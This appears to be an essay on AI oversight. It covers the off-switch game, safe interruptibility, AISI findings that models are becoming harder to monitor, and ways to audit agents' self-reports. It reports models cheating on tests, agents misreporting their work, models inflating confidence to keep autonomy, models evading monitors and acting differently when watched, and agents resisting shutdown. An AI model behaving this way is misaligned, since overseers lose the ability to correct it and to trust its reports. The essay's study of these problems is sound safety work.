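An operator with a misleading display can still recover if the machine lets them take control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would benefit from leaving its off switch working.

Their game has a robot, a person and one proposed action, which is worth U to the person. The person knows U. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure of U. It can act without asking, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce its plan and wait, in which case a rational person lets it act if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative.

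Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the person. The robot has to choose one option for all the values that U might have, whereas the person chooses the better option for the actual value. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a coding agent is considering reorganising a shared folder. There is an 80% chance that the user would like the change (10 points) and a 20% chance that it would ruin the user's own system (−30 points). Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average. Waiting for the user's answer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, because the user stops the agent in the bad case.

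The advantage shrinks if the user makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

8(1 − e) − 6e = 8 − 14e

which is more than 2 as long as e is below about 43%. An agent this unsure should put up with a fairly unreliable user. But if the agent is 99% sure that the user would like the change, waiting is better only if the user errs less than 3% of the time. An agent that is completely sure gains nothing by waiting, and loses by it if the user ever makes a mistake.

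A system is sometimes right to act without waiting for a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Not waiting is dangerous when the system is confident but wrong.

They also derive a general formula for people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

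σ²S − |μ|C

where S is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with U, on average, and C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Someone who approves everything has an S of zero, so the robot gains nothing by asking them.

Many users of coding agents come close to that. Suppose the user in the folder example approves every good change and, like Anthropic's testers, refuses only 13.6% of bad ones. The gain from waiting then falls from 6 points to about 0.8, so an interruption that costs the user 1 point is no longer worthwhile. An inattentive user catches fewer mistakes and also gives a well-designed agent less reason to ask.

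Designers can't fix this by making the agent as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too much uncertainty produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The robot does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. In the folder example, an overconfident agent would display too high a rating and underestimate the benefit of waiting for the user.

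### Where the argument breaks down

The result depends on the robot having the right goal and the right beliefs about how people's choices reveal it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey would prefer a guarantee that holds as long as one small, verified piece of software is correct. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

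Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another weakness. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, the robot might do better to learn from that source first and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this that deference depends on where an agent gets its information as well as on its calibration.

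The agent may also know things that the person doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an agent has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the agent knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

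| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1 point. If the agent runs the code on version 1.0 without asking and asks only on version 2.0, the average rises to 1.75. So an agent can do better by sometimes not asking, even when it shares the user's goals and the user is perfectly rational.

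If the agent told the user which version the code is for, the user would run it only when the versions matched, raising the average to 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove that the person can have the final say without lowering the average score if the agent can pass on everything it has observed. Some limited forms of communication, however, make the best strategy less deferential. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a preference-learning agent will accept shutdown if several conditions hold, including that the agent knows what the person has observed.

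*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a more pessimistic view of agents in general. It proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even to their own detriment.

The off-switch game describes an idealised agent, and developers do not build current language models to calculate the value of U, so the game can't predict whether a particular model will accept being stopped. It is more useful as a design target because it identifies what an agent needs to benefit from oversight: accurate uncertainty, a competent and attentive person, and a way for the two to share what they know.

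### What a machine learns from interruptions

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts this reliance on uncertainty with methods that make an agent indifferent to shutdown, or make it behave as if shutdown will never happen. These methods matter for machines that keep learning under human supervision.

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the main example. A warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Outdoor work therefore yields 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person intervened only to keep it dry.

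A search robot that learned from its runs could go wrong in the same way. Its driver takes over mostly in rubble, so the robot might learn to avoid rubble, where survivors are likely to be.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions stop having this effect in the long run, so that it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate how much reward will follow from each action. After every step, they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

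- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a person stops the robot outside, the next action it takes is to stop. Sarsa then lowers the value of going outside because of the lost reward, while Q-learning still uses the value of carrying the box. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

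The proofs need the robot to keep exploring, and it can't explore a situation in which somebody always stops it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the stop button fail some of the time at first. In one schedule that satisfies their proof, the chance that a press works at step t is

1 − c / log t

where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the button works 86% of the time after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million. A smaller c makes it more reliable but leaves the robot fewer chances to explore. Neither figure would be acceptable for an emergency stop beside a stairwell, so engineers would have to exempt that button and accept some bias in what the robot learns.

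*Enter the Matrix* (2017) objects that the method works only if this kind of schedule is slow enough. It proposes putting the interrupted robot into a simulation in which it seems to be working and earning reward as usual, so that it has no lost reward to learn from. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to groups of agents, where interruptions can change what the whole group learns.

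These results offer little direct reassurance about AI agents built on language models. Developers commonly train these agents with *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly towards whatever earned more reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradient and Sarsa among the methods that are not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all methods of this kind could be fixed easily. A coding agent doesn't normally learn during a session, so a user's interruptions bias its behaviour only if the developer later trains on records of such sessions.

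Operators also sometimes want a system to take interruptions into account. A car that will need its driver to take over at the end of a motorway should prepare for the handover. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that interruptions scheduled in advance may need a completely different solution, because the agent should plan for them without resisting them.

In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats the problem as part of *corrigibility*, the broader aim of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct what they see as their mistakes. Even an agent that learned nothing from past interruptions could work out from a description of its task that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing.

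### How well AI models report on their own work

Some of the agents described earlier gave inaccurate reports. Replit's agent wrongly reported that the deleted data could not be restored, and a web-browsing agent logged three items in a basket that held two. Neither case shows that the agent had learned to protect its autonomy. Kaddour and colleagues found that models also overestimate their chances of success when no bonus depends on the estimate, so a developer can't tell from a high rating alone whether a model is overconfident or has learned to inflate its ratings to keep its autonomy.

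The accuracy of self-reports varies with the task as well as the model. Zhao and colleagues tested three agents on two sets of tasks that involved calling software tools. On one set, the agents' stated confidence separated right actions from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.77. On the other, the stated confidence of two of the three agents did little better than chance. An operator who had learned to trust an agent's stated confidence on the first set would have been misled on the second.

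Models sometimes also cheat on tests, which inflates their success rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, built a monitor to count such attempts, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. In one evaluation, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model tried to cheat so persistently that it set off a security alert. It did no damage, but a developer who recorded only whether models passed could not have told cheating from success.

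### The December 2026 monitoring findings

An operator who distrusts an agent's own rating can look at other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Many monitors are AI models that read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

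On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team expected. An earlier AISI report, introduced in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how this might happen.

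Models can now solve harder problems without writing down any reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning has none to check in these cases.

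Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do this over very long texts. In simulated tests, they also more often avoided detection by a monitor with access only to their actions.

These tests measured what models can do when researchers instruct them to, not how often they do it in ordinary use. In the test with the action monitor, the model with the highest rate of undetected success was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it still refused to take part in 64% of runs. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

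AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. This is a problem for earned autonomy, because an agent builds its record under supervision and then works unsupervised. A thousand clean runs under monitoring are therefore weaker evidence about unmonitored work for such an agent than for a search robot, because monitoring doesn't affect how much the robot's wheels slip.

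### Independent estimates

The most direct remedy is to base the switch on an estimate that the system doesn't produce itself. In the invented example, if a second model's estimate determines whether the agent can skip approval, the agent's own report no longer affects the bonus, so the agent again earns the most by reporting accurately.

An independent estimate can also be more informative, as Zhao and colleagues found on hard programming problems. They simulated a gate that sent the least trustworthy half of an agent's actions to a person. The remaining actions were right 5 to 30 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. But reviewing half of all actions could easily exhaust a person, so a real gate would have to send far fewer.

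A display could also use the agent's internal states, which Mammen and colleagues used to predict success. Readings of these states don't depend on what the agent reports, but rewarding high readings during training would encourage the agent to produce them, just as the bonus encouraged high ratings.

The same caution applies to a second model that judges the agent's work, because an agent rewarded in training for that model's approval may learn to produce work that looks right to it. But Zhao and colleagues found that showing an agent its scores raised the share of tasks it completed by about 12 and 14 percentage points on two benchmarks. A developer who wants that benefit could use one estimate to advise the agent and a different one to decide its autonomy.

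The search robot's health bar already has some of this independence, because the robot's navigation software has no figure of its own to inflate.

### Auditing the outcomes

An *outcome audit* compares an agent's ratings with what happened. In the invented example, tasks whose ratings the agent inflates to 90% succeed only 80% of the time. Suppose an auditor checks 100 of these tasks and raises a concern if fewer than 85 succeeded. This rule would flag the inflated display about 87% of the time and wrongly flag an accurate one about 4% of the time.

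The auditor might become suspicious without seeing the outcomes. An agent that followed the incentive perfectly would never report a figure between 70% and 90%, and would report exactly 90% unusually often. Real reports would be noisier, but a cluster just above the threshold would be a good reason to look more closely.

Audits have to use randomly chosen tasks that the agent did without help, because a user's corrections make the agent look more successful on supervised tasks. Someone also has to judge success independently. If 10 of the 100 tasks passed their tests only because the agent cheated, and the auditor counted them as successes, the inflated display could look perfectly calibrated.

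An audit also comes too late for the tasks it covers, so, like earned autonomy, it works best for frequent, reversible actions.

### Separating the reporter from the beneficiary

Developers could also train one model to do the work and another to predict whether it will succeed, rewarding the predictor for accuracy with no bonus for letting the agent proceed. This removes the incentive to report an 80% chance of success as 90%. OpenAI's automated reviewer is similarly separate from the agent it checks.

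Estimates can be inaccurate even after the incentive is removed. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the separate copies that gave the estimates gained nothing if the work went ahead, yet they were still overconfident. A developer who separates the two jobs therefore still needs audits to find honest mistakes.

The company that sells an agent may also benefit from a confident display, because customers tend to prefer an agent that interrupts them less. Separating two models inside the company does not remove this incentive. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify an agent's maximum autonomy, which would help if the body ran its own tests instead of relying on the developer's figures.

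The agent's own rating can still be useful. For example, if an agent that would gain by reporting 90% reports 40% instead, the user should probably check its work.
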